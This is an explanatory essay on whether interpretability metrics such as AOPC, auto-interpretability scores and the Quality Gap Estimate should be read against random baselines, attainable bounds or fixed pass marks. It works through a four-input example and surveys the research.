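# Should interpretability metrics be scored against random baselines or absolute standards?

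## What is being scored, and three ways to read a score

Interpretability researchers try to explain how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. They produce far more explanations than anyone could check by hand, so they have also built metrics to score them. There are three ways to judge whether a score of, for example, 0.75 is good. Researchers can rank it against the scores of random or alternative explanations, compare it with a fixed pass mark, or place it between the worst and best scores that any explanation of that model could get. These methods can lead to different answers for the same explanation, even when the model has only four inputs.

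### Two kinds of explanation

An attribution is a list of numbers that shows how much each input feature contributed to a model's output. Input features can be the words of a review, the pixels of a photograph or the fields of an application form. A US lender that refuses someone credit has to send them a list of the "principal reasons". If a machine-learning model made the decision, the lender can use an attribution to score every field on the application form, then report the few that counted most against the applicant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) studies a procedure of this kind that a US bank has proposed.

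The applicant may find such a letter convincing even if the model refused them for some other reason. The letter needs to be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model computes. Human approval is evidence only about an explanation's plausibility, which is its agreement with what people would have picked out themselves. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for language models that point to evidence for their answers, separates faithfulness from plausibility. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) also measures the two separately.

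A feature explanation is a short description of what activates an internal unit of a model. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) took a sentence that begins "I spoke with her" and looked up the descriptions of units active on some of its words. One description was "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence".

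These units are usually not the model's own neurons, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers instead train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the model's internal activations. At a given layer, the model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector x of n numbers. The SAE's encoder turns x into a much longer vector z, almost all of whose m entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, which apart from a constant term is

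x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z. A larger λ pushes more entries of z to zero. Each entry is called a latent, and a feature explanation describes one latent. Researchers hope that each latent's direction matches one concept the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) makes z 32 times as long as x, giving 73,728 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model.

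Neither kind of explanation normally comes with an answer key. For an attribution, the key would be a list of true contributions to the model's prediction, which may differ from whatever is responsible for the outcome in the world. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) draws this distinction and explains why the list is hard to get. Measuring what an input feature contributes requires removing it and seeing how the prediction changes. A removed word or patch of pixels has to be replaced with something, and the resulting input may be unlike anything in the training data. Researchers can design synthetic data to avoid this problem, but they can rarely avoid it with natural data.

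One attribution method can't be used to validate another, either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of several methods across four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Latents are no easier to validate. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) points out that the "true features" of a language model are unknown, so the field relies on proxy metrics.

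### From an explanation to a number

For attributions, the usual proxy is an experiment on the model. If an attribution is right about which input features matter, removing those ones should make the output fall quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a metric for image classifiers, the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. In the form that Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use, it is

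AOPC(f, x, r) = (1/N) · Σ [ f(x) − f(x without r₁, …, rᵢ) ], summed over i = 1 to N

where f is the model, x is an input with N input features, and r is the order in which to remove them. One removes the first input feature and notes how far the output has dropped from its original value, then removes the second as well and notes the total drop, and carries on until nothing is left. AOPC is the average of those N drops. An input feature that goes early counts towards nearly all of them, so the score is high when the important ones go first. Only the order matters. Two attributions that put the input features in the same order get the same AOPC, however different their numbers are.

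Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when input features are removed from the highest-scored to the lowest, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the AOPC when they are removed in the opposite order, and lower is better, because removing unimportant features should not change the output. For a selected passage of text, DeYoung and colleagues defined comprehensiveness as how far the predicted probability falls without the passage, and sufficiency as how far it falls with only the passage. To score a whole ranking of words, they averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

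Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give the same explanation very different scores. For example, if a model's output is high when either of two words is present, an explanation that names only one of them scores well on sufficiency, because that word alone keeps the output high. It scores badly on comprehensiveness, because the output stays high when that word is removed and the other remains. Shanklin and colleagues show that for some models and inputs, the two measures rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Someone who has decided how to interpret a score may therefore still have to choose which measure to use.

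Feature explanations get their numbers differently. An auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model, given a latent's description, predicts where that latent is active. In the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, a first language model sees 40 snippets of text that activated the latent, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a description. A second model gets the description and some other snippets, and does one of the following tasks:

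- Simulation: it predicts how active the latent is at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.
- Detection: it judges whether a whole snippet activates the latent.
- Fuzzing: it sees snippets with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the latent.

Pure guessing earns 0 on simulation but 0.5 on detection, so a score of 0.5 is a fair correlation on simulation but no better than guessing on detection (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*). The feminine-pronoun description got 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. A vaguer description from the same sentence, which starts "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas", got 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, and the fuzzing score is not much better than tossing a coin.

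There is some evidence that these scores track human judgment. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Simulation is at least five times as expensive to run as the other two. But the scores also depend on the text used for testing. For one small language model, van der Ben and colleagues found that the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four bodies of text. Part of that variation may reflect real differences, since a latent can be specific to one kind of writing, but individual latents also scored inconsistently on two similar collections of general web text.

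### Two meanings of "baseline"

Papers on these metrics use "baseline" to mean two different things. One is the value that replaces a removed input feature, which "replacement value" describes more clearly. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the population average, a sample from the training data, and a blurred copy of the image as common choices. Edin and colleagues use the mask token, which many language models have as a placeholder for a hidden word.

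Elsewhere, a baseline is the score that a random explanation gets, used for comparison. Sun and colleagues use randomly chosen words as their "Random baseline". Korznikov and colleagues use SAEs with some parts frozen at random values. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) randomizes the language model itself.

Samek and colleagues use both meanings of "baseline" in one experiment, and both involve chance. They overwrite 9-by-9 blocks of pixels with random values, so the replacement value is random noise. Then they plot each method's AOPC relative to a "random baseline", an explanation that lists the blocks in random order. Changing the replacement value changes the model's outputs and therefore the raw score, while changing the random comparison changes only what the raw score is measured against.

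### One score, three readings

Edin and colleagues give two models small enough to work through on paper. Each takes four inputs that are either 0 or 1, multiplies them by fixed weights and adds up the results. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. With all four inputs at 1, both models output 1.0. Removing an input means replacing it with 0, which lowers the output by exactly that input's weight. Unusually, the correct answer is known, because the weights are the true contributions.

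Write w₁ for the weight of the input that goes first, w₂ for the next, and so on. The first drop is w₁, the second is w₁ + w₂, and by the end w₁ has counted four times, w₂ three times, w₃ twice and w₄ once:

AOPC = (4w₁ + 3w₂ + 2w₃ + w₄) / 4

Suppose someone runs an attribution method on both models. For the first, it returns the correct order, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, and the score is (1.6 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.75. For the second, it returns the order 0.2, 0.7, 0.0, 0.1, and the score is (0.8 + 2.1 + 0.0 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.75 again. But the second explanation is wrong about the most important input, because it ranks an input with a weight of 0.2 ahead of the one with a weight of 0.7.

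Four inputs have only 24 possible orders, so one can score them all and see where 0.75 falls.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in order of removal | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.0, 0.1 |
| AOPC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest and highest AOPC of any order | 0.50 and 0.75 | 0.35 and 0.90 |
| Rank among the 24 orders | 1st | 8th |
| Position between lowest and highest | 1.00 | 0.73 |
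| Fixed mark of 0.7 | pass | pass |
| Top 5% of orders | pass | fail |

A fixed standard is a pass mark that someone chooses in the metric's own units before seeing any comparison scores. Round-number marks are common. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the 2023 work behind simulation scoring, reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 had explanations scoring at least 0.8. In the four-input example, both explanations clear a mark of 0.7, but the mark is easier to reach for the second model, where 9 of the 24 orders reach it, than for the first, where 5 do. At a mark of 0.8, every explanation of the first model fails, including the correct one. The formula's divisor also affects which explanations pass. The original formula of Samek and colleagues divides by the number of removals plus one, which would lower both scores to 0.60, below the 0.7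 mark.

A relative score is a score's rank among those of other explanations. The first explanation beats all 23 alternatives. The second ranks 8th, so a random order has a one-in-three chance of doing at least as well, and a top-5% threshold would accept only the first. Subtracting the average random score would hide this difference, because the average over the 24 orders is 0.625 for both models and the result is 0.125 in each case. The top 5% is also a strict threshold with so few alternatives, because only the single best order can meet it. For the second model, the order 0.7, 0.2, 0.0, 0.1 fails even though it swaps only the two smallest contributions.

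A scaled score is the position of a score between the floor and the ceiling for the same model and input, which is the idea behind Normalized AOPC. The second explanation gets (0.75 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35), or 0.73, and the near miss with the two smallest weights swapped gets 0.95. That seems a fairer description of both. But someone has to choose a pass mark for scaled scores too. A mark of 0.7 would pass both explanations in the table, while 0.8 would pass only the first.

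Real models show the same spread. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest attainable AOPC averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. The problem can also arise within a single model. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) illustrates this with two predictions whose explanations get identical scores, even though one explanation is better than most of its alternatives and the other is only average.

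We can tell that the second explanation is suspect because we can see the weights. A lender with a real credit model has only the score of 0.75. A researcher with a description of a latent is in a harder position, because nobody can list every possible description as we can list all 24 orders. Before relying on an explanation, should they compare its score with the scores of random or alternative explanations, a threshold fixed in advance, or the worst and best attainable scores?

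## The case for ranking an explanation against its alternatives

Whether a user should look for a better explanation depends on how other explanations of the same prediction would have scored, which a raw score doesn't show. Eiras-Franco and colleagues ask "How good is e compared to the whole set of alternative explanations?", where e is the explanation in hand. In their example, two explanations have identical scores, but one beats most of its alternatives and the other is only average. The user can keep the first but has reason to try another method for the second.

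The difference matters to a lender too. Suppose it sends two refusal letters, and the attributions behind them have the same score. If that score is only average for one applicant, then shuffling the fields on their form at random would probably have produced an explanation that scored about as well. An applicant who pays off a debt because of that letter may be fixing something the model hardly used.

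### The percentile of an explanation

A percentile answers the question directly. AOPC depends only on the order in which input features go, so an input with N input features has N! distinct explanations, where N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. The percentile of an explanation is the share of those orders that score lower than it does on the same model and input:

percentile(r) = 100 × (number of orders that score below r) / N!

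The two four-input explanations tied at 0.75, but the correct one scores higher than 23 of the 24 possible orders of its inputs (96th percentile), while the flawed one scores higher than 16 of 24 (67th percentile).

Rescaling the scores also leaves their percentiles unchanged. Dividing by N + 1 instead of N shrinks every order's score by the same proportion, so both percentiles stay the same.

Scoring every possible order of the input features quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Ten features can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, which a computer can work through if the model is small. Twenty can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. A photograph cut into 49 blocks has about 6 × 10⁶² possible orders, and scoring each one means running the model about 49 times.

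To estimate a percentile without scoring every order, one can draw 100 random orders, score them, and count how many the explanation beats. The standard error is about 5 percentage points for an explanation near the middle and about 2 for one near the 95th percentile. A lender with a small model and a 20-field form would need about 2,000 runs of the model, which takes little compute. The photograph would need about 5,000 runs of a much larger network, and a researcher may have thousands of photographs.

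Eiras-Franco and colleagues wanted a number that takes little computation, shows whether an explanation is above or below average, and ranks explanations in the same order as the raw score.

### Comparing with random explanations

The simplest estimate is to score one random explanation and subtract:

gap = q(e) − q(random)

where q is any metric on which higher is better. A positive gap means that the explanation beat the random one.

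This works well for averages over many inputs. Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and removed the first 100 blocks of each image, about 16% of its area. One of their methods produced sensitivity heatmaps, which rate each pixel by how much a tiny change to it would affect the output. Including a random order in the comparison showed that these heatmaps did worse than random on SUN397, a dataset of scenes. On another dataset, MIT Places, the same method and classifier beat the random order, at least for the first removals. The classifier was trained on MIT Places images, and Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 images were too different from these for the sensitivities to mean much.

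For a single explanation, one random draw is a poor guide. In the first four-input model, a random order can score anything from 0.50 to 0.75, so the correct explanation's gap could be anywhere from 0.25 down to zero. Averaging over K random explanations makes the comparison steadier:

gap = q(e) − [q(random₁) + … + q(randomₖ)] / K

The error in the average over K random explanations shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, but the computation grows in proportion to K, because each random explanation must be scored in full.

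In *IROF*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) used random explanations to compare existing metrics with their own, which removes whole segments of an image instead of square blocks. With each metric, they scored an attribution method and a random choice of segments or pixels on the same 40 images, then ran a paired t-test on the differences. They reasoned that a sensitive metric should make it possible to reject the hypothesis that the method is no better than chance. For saliency maps, another name for sensitivity heatmaps, the p-value was 0.0000036 when their metric replaced segments with the average color, and 0.009 with the metric of Samek and colleagues. Two of the five p-values in this comparison are 0.12 and 0.06, although Rieger and Hansen state that all five are below 0.05. In both cases the replacement value was black, so the choice of replacement value determined whether the method appeared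 to beat chance.

A test like this is about a method's average performance. With enough images, even a tiny advantage over random choice becomes statistically significant, and a significant result does not show that any one explanation is good. (The comparison behind a p-value need not be a random explanation, either. Randomized networks can also supply it.)

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, borrowed a formula from weather forecasting. They were comparing attribution methods for networks that look at a temperature map and work out which decade it comes from, and they wanted to use several metrics at once. One of the metrics runs from 0 to 1, another from −1 to 1, and a third from 0 upwards with 0 as the best score. Their skill score puts all of them on one scale:

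skill = (q(e) − q(random)) / (q(perfect) − q(random))

An explanation that matches a random one gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. But "perfect" means the metric's theoretical maximum, which may be unreachable for a given model. If the maximum is 1 and random orders average 0.625, both four-input explanations get (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.33. The formula leaves out the highest score achievable on each model, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

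### Comparing with the reverse order

Eiras-Franco and colleagues replace the random explanation with a carefully chosen bad one. Their Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) is the explanation's score minus the score of its inverse, which ranks the same input features in the opposite order:

QGE = q(e) − q(inverse of e)

Their example is an attribution for four input features, [0.1, −0.1, 9.0, 4.0]. The inverse has the same values in reverse rank order, so the feature with the lowest value gets the highest, and the result is [4.0, 9.0, −0.1, 0.1]. Flipping the sign of every value would also reverse the order, but some metrics only accept values within certain limits, and the original values are already within them.

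Intuitively, most random orders should score between an explanation and its inverse, so an explanation that scores far above its inverse is probably well above average. If the gap between the two scores is close to zero, the order makes little difference to the score, however high that score is. If the gap is negative, the reversed order would have served the user better. The calculation takes two scorings, the same as a comparison with one random explanation.

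For metrics that remove input features one by one, QGE combines two tests. Pixel flipping, the version that Eiras-Franco and colleagues use most, keeps the highest-ranked features, sets the rest to zero, and averages the model's output over every possible number of features kept. Scoring the inverse ranking keeps the lowest-ranked features instead, so the highest-ranked are removed first. Each removal order gives a curve of the model's output, and QGE is the area between the two curves. That area is large only if the explanation gets both ends of the ranking right.

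*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) arrives at the same area by considering what should replace the removed parts of an image. It notes that Samek and colleagues had discussed something similar in an appendix that later papers did not take up. Suppose the model's output ranges from 0 to 1 and averages R under random removal. When the most important parts go first, a good explanation makes the output fall faster than random removal does, but the average can't go below 0, so the explanation can beat random removal by at most R. When the least important parts go first, a good explanation keeps the output higher, but the average can't exceed 1, so the margin is at most 1 − R. A realistic replacement, such as a patch painted in by an image generator, disturbs the model less and gives a high R, which leaves plenty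 of room in the first test and little in the second. Adding the two margins gives a score whose maximum is 1 whatever R is.

They tested this on 100 images with 40 combinations of replacement value, patch size and network, ranking five attribution methods and a random order for each combination. Removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. The combined measure produced 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighboring methods or methods near the bottom. Subtracting the random score alone could not have reduced the number of rankings, because it lowers every method's score by the same amount within a combination.

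### How well the gap tracks the raw score

Eiras-Franco and colleagues first tested QGE on two datasets with few enough variables to list every possible explanation, that is, every order of the variables. Avila has 10 variables, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and Glass Identification has 9, which gives 9! = 362,880. The researchers trained a small network on each dataset, took five inputs, and computed the pixel-flipping score and the QGE of every order.

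They then measured how far the two numbers agree, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of explanations that the two numbers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.70 on Avila and 0.74 on Glass. A tau of 0.70 means that QGE kept 85% of pairs in the order of their raw scores and reversed the rest. Averaging over random explanations took more than six of them to do as well, so it needed more than seven scorings where QGE needed two. QGE's lead was smaller on Spearman's rank correlation, another measure of agreement, where it did as well as averaging over about four random explanations on Avila and five on Glass.

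Comparing against a single random explanation means subtracting from each explanation's score the score of its own random order. This reverses a pair of explanations only if their two random scores differ by more than the explanations' scores do, and in the direction that cancels the difference. When the explanations are also random orders, each condition holds half the time, so the method reverses a quarter of pairs and tau is 0.5, whatever the model, apart from ties. QGE's reported gains over a single random explanation, 0.198 on Avila and 0.241 on Glass, are consistent with this.

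This also shows that the test is slightly unfair to random explanations as a baseline, because the reversals happen only when each explanation gets its own random draws. Subtracting the average score of one shared set of random orders from the score of every explanation of a prediction can't change how those explanations rank, though an unlucky set would still put the zero point too high or too low. Tau is therefore best read as a measure of how much noise a comparison adds. It isn't a reason to use QGE to choose between explanations of one prediction, because the raw score already ranks them.

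QGE's lead is smaller on larger inputs. These have too many possible orders to list, so Eiras-Franco and colleagues drew 10,000 random explanations for each of 25 inputs. They tested five networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and removed blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. QGE's tau was 0.108 to 0.150 higher than one random explanation's. If one random explanation gives 0.5, QGE's tau was 0.61 to 0.65, so it reversed nearly a fifth of pairs. When they removed single pixels instead, the gain was only 0.016 to 0.040. In the two small datasets, at least, QGE did best among high-scoring explanations, which people are most likely to use.

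Agreement with the raw score can be good even when the model has learned nothing. The largest gain of all, 0.434, came from an untrained network on Avila for which every order scored almost the same.

How much QGE helps also depends on the metric. On two ImageNet networks, it improved tau by only 0.007 and 0.009 for Faithfulness Correlation, compared with 0.35 to 0.40 for two other faithfulness metrics. Faithfulness Correlation removes random groups of input features and checks whether the drop in output correlates with each group's total attribution. Because the groups are random, the same explanation can get quite different scores from one run to the next, and Eiras-Franco and colleagues think this noise hides whatever the inverse could have added.

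To test whether QGE makes a metric more reliable, they also disturbed the input or the network's weights, slightly in some runs and severely in others. A reliable metric should give similar scores and rank attribution methods in the same order after a slight disturbance, but its results should change after a severe one. A summary score averages four measures of this behavior, and the best possible score is 1.

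| | One random explanation | QGE |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, Fashion-MNIST | 0.579 | 0.801 |
| Pixel flipping, ImageNet | 0.634 | 0.849 |
| Relevance Rank Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 0.599 | 0.598 |
| Relevance Rank Accuracy, ImageNet | 0.594 | 0.568 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 0.585 | 0.587 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy, ImageNet | 0.596 | 0.619 |

With QGE, pixel flipping improved a lot on both Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and the other dataset, mainly because its ranking of methods now changed when the disturbance was severe. QGE made no real difference to the other two metrics, which check whether an attribution falls inside a region people have marked as relevant. The pixel-flipping result is promising but narrow, because the experiment covered only three attribution methods.

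### What a gap leaves out

QGE is a difference between two scores, in the metric's own units, so it does not determine an explanation's percentile. In the four-input models, reversing the correct explanation of the first model gives an AOPC of 0.50, as does reversing the flawed explanation of the second. Both explanations therefore have a QGE of 0.25, although one is at the 96th percentile and the other at the 67th.

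This happens in any model that simply adds up contributions. An input feature that counts four times in one order counts once in the reverse, one that counts three times counts twice, and so on. The two scores always add up to the same total, which is 1.25 in both models here. So

QGE = AOPC − (1.25 − AOPC) = 2 × AOPC − 1.25

This is exactly twice the explanation's lead over the average random order. In such a model, QGE gives a perfect estimate of the distance from the average without any random draws, and it never reverses a pair. But it doesn't measure how widely the scores are spread. The largest possible lead over the average is 0.125 in the first model and 0.275 in the second. QGE can show that a score of 0.75 is high for one model and ordinary for another if their average scores differ, but not if only the spreads differ.

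Dividing the lead by the standard deviation of the random scores would correct for the spread. The correct explanation is then 1.7 standard deviations above average and the flawed one 0.7. But estimating the standard deviation takes a fair number of random orders, and their scores already give the percentile.

The reversed pairs come from models in which input features interact. Suppose a model reads four words and outputs 1 if at least one of the words A and B is present, while the other two words have no effect. The output falls only once both A and B are removed, so AOPC depends on how early that happens. The table gives four possible removal orders, with a dash for either of the other two words.

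| Order of removal | AOPC | AOPC of the reverse | QGE | Orders that score lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, –, – | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 20 of 24 |
| A, –, B, – | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 12 of 24 |
| –, A, B, – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 12 of 24 |
| A, –, –, B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0 of 24 |

The bottom two orders have the same QGE, even though one beats half of all orders and the other beats none. A user who read a QGE of zero as "average" would be wrong about the last order, which ties for the lowest possible score. A positive QGE therefore shows only that an explanation beats its own reverse. Eiras-Franco and colleagues found, as they had hoped, that QGE values centered on zero across all orders, but this must be true for any model, because every order with a gap of +0.2 has a reverse with a gap of −0.2.

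But disagreement with the raw score isn't always a fault. The middle two orders have the same AOPC, and QGE prefers the one that puts an important word first, which seems right because the other starts with a word that has no effect. Kendall's tau counts any disagreement with the raw score as an error, which makes sense only if the raw score is more accurate than QGE. The more consistent rankings that Blücher and colleagues found, and the improvement in reliability for pixel flipping, suggest that some of the 15% of reversed pairs may be corrections, though neither result shows how many.

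### Ranking against other methods

Random orders are a fairly weak baseline because, as Eiras-Franco and colleagues note, they often score lower than the explanations that existing methods produce. Several methods could all score above the 99th percentile, and a sample of 100 random orders would not distinguish between them. The alternative is to rank the methods against each other.

In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) give a reason to prefer ranks to raw scores by showing that people can often get a good score by adjusting the test. They scored three common attribution methods, LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), saliency and KernelSHAP, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a scale where lower is better. By choosing among settings that other researchers had used, they lowered LRP's score from 25.20 to 7.86 without changing the explanations.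 A fixed pass mark would offer little protection against this unless the settings were fixed too.

A single ranking can be manipulated in the same way. When random noise replaced the removed pixels, saliency ranked first with 20.23 and LRP last with 25.19 (lower scores are better). When blurring replaced them, LRP ranked first with 19.31 and saliency second with 22.96. On a set of chest X-rays, Wickstrøm and colleagues could make any of the three methods rank first. Using percentiles among random orders would remove part of the effect, because blurring changes the scores of random orders too. It can't remove all of it, because two explanations of the same prediction that swap places on the raw score also swap places on the percentile.

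They propose ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks. With three block sizes, three ways of replacing pixels, and attributions either normalized or not, each dataset had 18 settings. Over four datasets, the average rank was 0.29 for LRP, 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for saliency, where 0 is the best possible. The standard deviations were 0.14, 0.31 and 0.30, so the gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is small relative to the variation, though LRP's rank was steadier. A method has to do well under many settings to rank first, and a researcher has much less room to pick a favorable setting. Researchers still have to judge which settings to include, and running all of them multiplies the computation.

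Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that their ranks depend on which methods take part, and that comparing ranks across tasks is not meaningful. In their formula, a method that always comes second out of three gets 1/3. Adding a fourth method that always comes last changes this to 1/4, a better score for the same explanations. The set of all orders has the advantage here because it depends only on the input.

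## The case for fixed standards

An explanation can beat nearly all its alternatives and still be of little use, either because the alternatives are all bad or because the differences are tiny. A fixed standard guards against both problems because it sets the score an explanation must reach, in the metric's own units. But someone has to choose that score, and few of the standards in use have much evidence to support them.

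### The size of the difference

Eiras-Franco and colleagues scored every possible order of the variables in their two small datasets, using networks at several stages of training. Each score is an average of the model's output, which runs from 0 to 1, and the spread of the scores depends heavily on how much the network has learned.

| Network | Avila: accuracy | Avila: standard deviation of scores | Glass: accuracy | Glass: standard deviation of scores |
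|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.99 | 0.191 | 0.77 | 0.198 |
| Partly trained | 0.75 | 0.105 | 0.60 | 0.168 |
| Untrained | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.007 |

For each of these networks, the explanation with the best order gets a top percentile. An explanation one standard deviation above average keeps the output about 0.19 higher for the trained Avila network, but only 0.001 higher for the untrained one. Whatever the shape of the distribution, at most 1% of explanations are more than ten standard deviations from the average, so at least 99% of the untrained network's explanations score within about 0.01 of its average. Someone who saw only the percentile could not tell that picking a high-ranking explanation over a random one gains almost nothing for the untrained network.

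A pass mark works only if it applies to the right quantity. If a model returned 0.9 for every input, all its explanations would score 0.9 on pixel flipping. They would all score 0 on AOPC and QGE, and so would fail any positive pass mark.

### Beating chance is a low bar

An explanation can score far above chance and still be wrong in ways that matter. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested two common attribution methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input features. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for nearby inputs. The researchers trained 85 models to predict California house prices from 8 input features and another 85 to predict the quality of red wine from 11. For each dataset, they kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best model's, which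 left 16 for houses and 27 for wine.

Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, where testers use it when they can't say what the correct output is. They state how two outputs should be related and look for violations. For feature attributions, one requirement is that shifting an input feature with a high attribution should move the prediction more than shifting one with a low attribution by the same amount. A stricter requirement is that the response should be proportional, so if the top feature has twice the attribution of the second, shifting it should move the prediction twice as far, within a set tolerance.

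| | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between attributions and the model's responses (random attributions: about 0) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Cases where the top feature fails to move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Low-attribution features that still matter (random attributions: 100%) | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
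| Violations of the proportional requirement | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Both methods rank features far better than chance on both datasets. But on the wine dataset, more than two-thirds of the explanations misstate the relative effects of their two top-ranked features. This may not matter to a user who needs only the order, but it would usually mislead one who reads the numbers as effect sizes.

These figures don't show that SHAP is wrong in 70% of cases. If a model adds two input features with equal weights, and an input is 2 above average on the first and 1 above average on the second, SHAP correctly gives the first feature twice the attribution, because it contributed twice as much to the prediction's departure from the average. But shifting either feature by the same amount changes the output equally, so this correct explanation violates the proportional requirement. Spieker and colleagues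 accept that a violation is a reason to look further and not necessarily a failure. They chose the size of the shift after preliminary experiments and did not fully study how much it affects the results.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a fixed standard in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training covered the kinds of altered input those interventions produce. This makes the standard explicit, so critics can dispute whether the interventions suit the explanation, but the definition doesn't determine what the tolerance should be.

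### Requirements that stay the same

Unlike a rank among methods, a fixed standard doesn't change when someone adds another method to the comparison, so researchers can compare results from different years without rerunning every old method. Percentiles among all possible orders also have this advantage.

A fixed standard also suits rules that people have to obey. The official interpretation of the US regulation on credit refusals, which Shanklin and colleagues discuss, requires that the reasons in a refusal letter "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It also says that "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded". Neither requirement depends on how well other attribution methods perform, so a lender that names the wrong reason can't defend itself by showing that every other method would have done worse.

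A numerical threshold sets a fixed standard only if the test stays the same. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the random choice of text examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on one small language model, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. On three of their four metrics, the ten highest-scoring latents from one random draw overlapped with the ten from another draw of the same text about as much as chance would predict, or less. A latent that scores above 0.8 on one draw may well fall below it on the next. A rule requiring a score of 0.8 would therefore have to specify the text, the sampling, the number of draws and the language models that write and score the descriptions.

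### Where the pass marks come from

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, set a mark that researchers were still using eight years later. They wanted to label units of image-recognition networks with concepts such as "lamp". For each unit, they took the locations where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the regions that people had labeled as showing the concept. The score is the intersection over union:

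IoU = area that both regions cover / area that at least one of them covers

A unit counts as a detector if its intersection over union (IoU) with some concept exceeds 0.04. Two regions of equal size reach that threshold when they share about 8% of each region's area.

Bau and colleagues don't derive the 0.04 threshold. They defend it by saying that a different threshold would change the number of detectors in every network but leave the networks in the same order. That's reasonable if the aim is to compare networks, and *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) borrows the threshold for chest X-ray models on the same grounds. But it doesn't justify calling an individual unit interpretable, as *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) does when it uses 0.04 to count 407 interpretable detectors among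 512 directions in one network. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the threshold surprisingly low and criticizes the lack of an explanation for it.

Two of the original experiments come close to testing the 0.04 mark. In one, human raters accepted 71% of the labels for units that people had been able to interpret in the network's last convolutional layer and 37% in its first, compared with 91% and 82% for labels that people had written. But Bau and colleagues reported these figures by layer and not by IoU, so we can't tell from them whether labels become trustworthy at 0.04 or at 0.2. In the other experiment, the researchers rotated the activations of one layer at random, which preserves all the information but mixes the units together. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so 0.04 is much harder to reach by chance than by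 learning, although random mixtures still reached it for some concepts.

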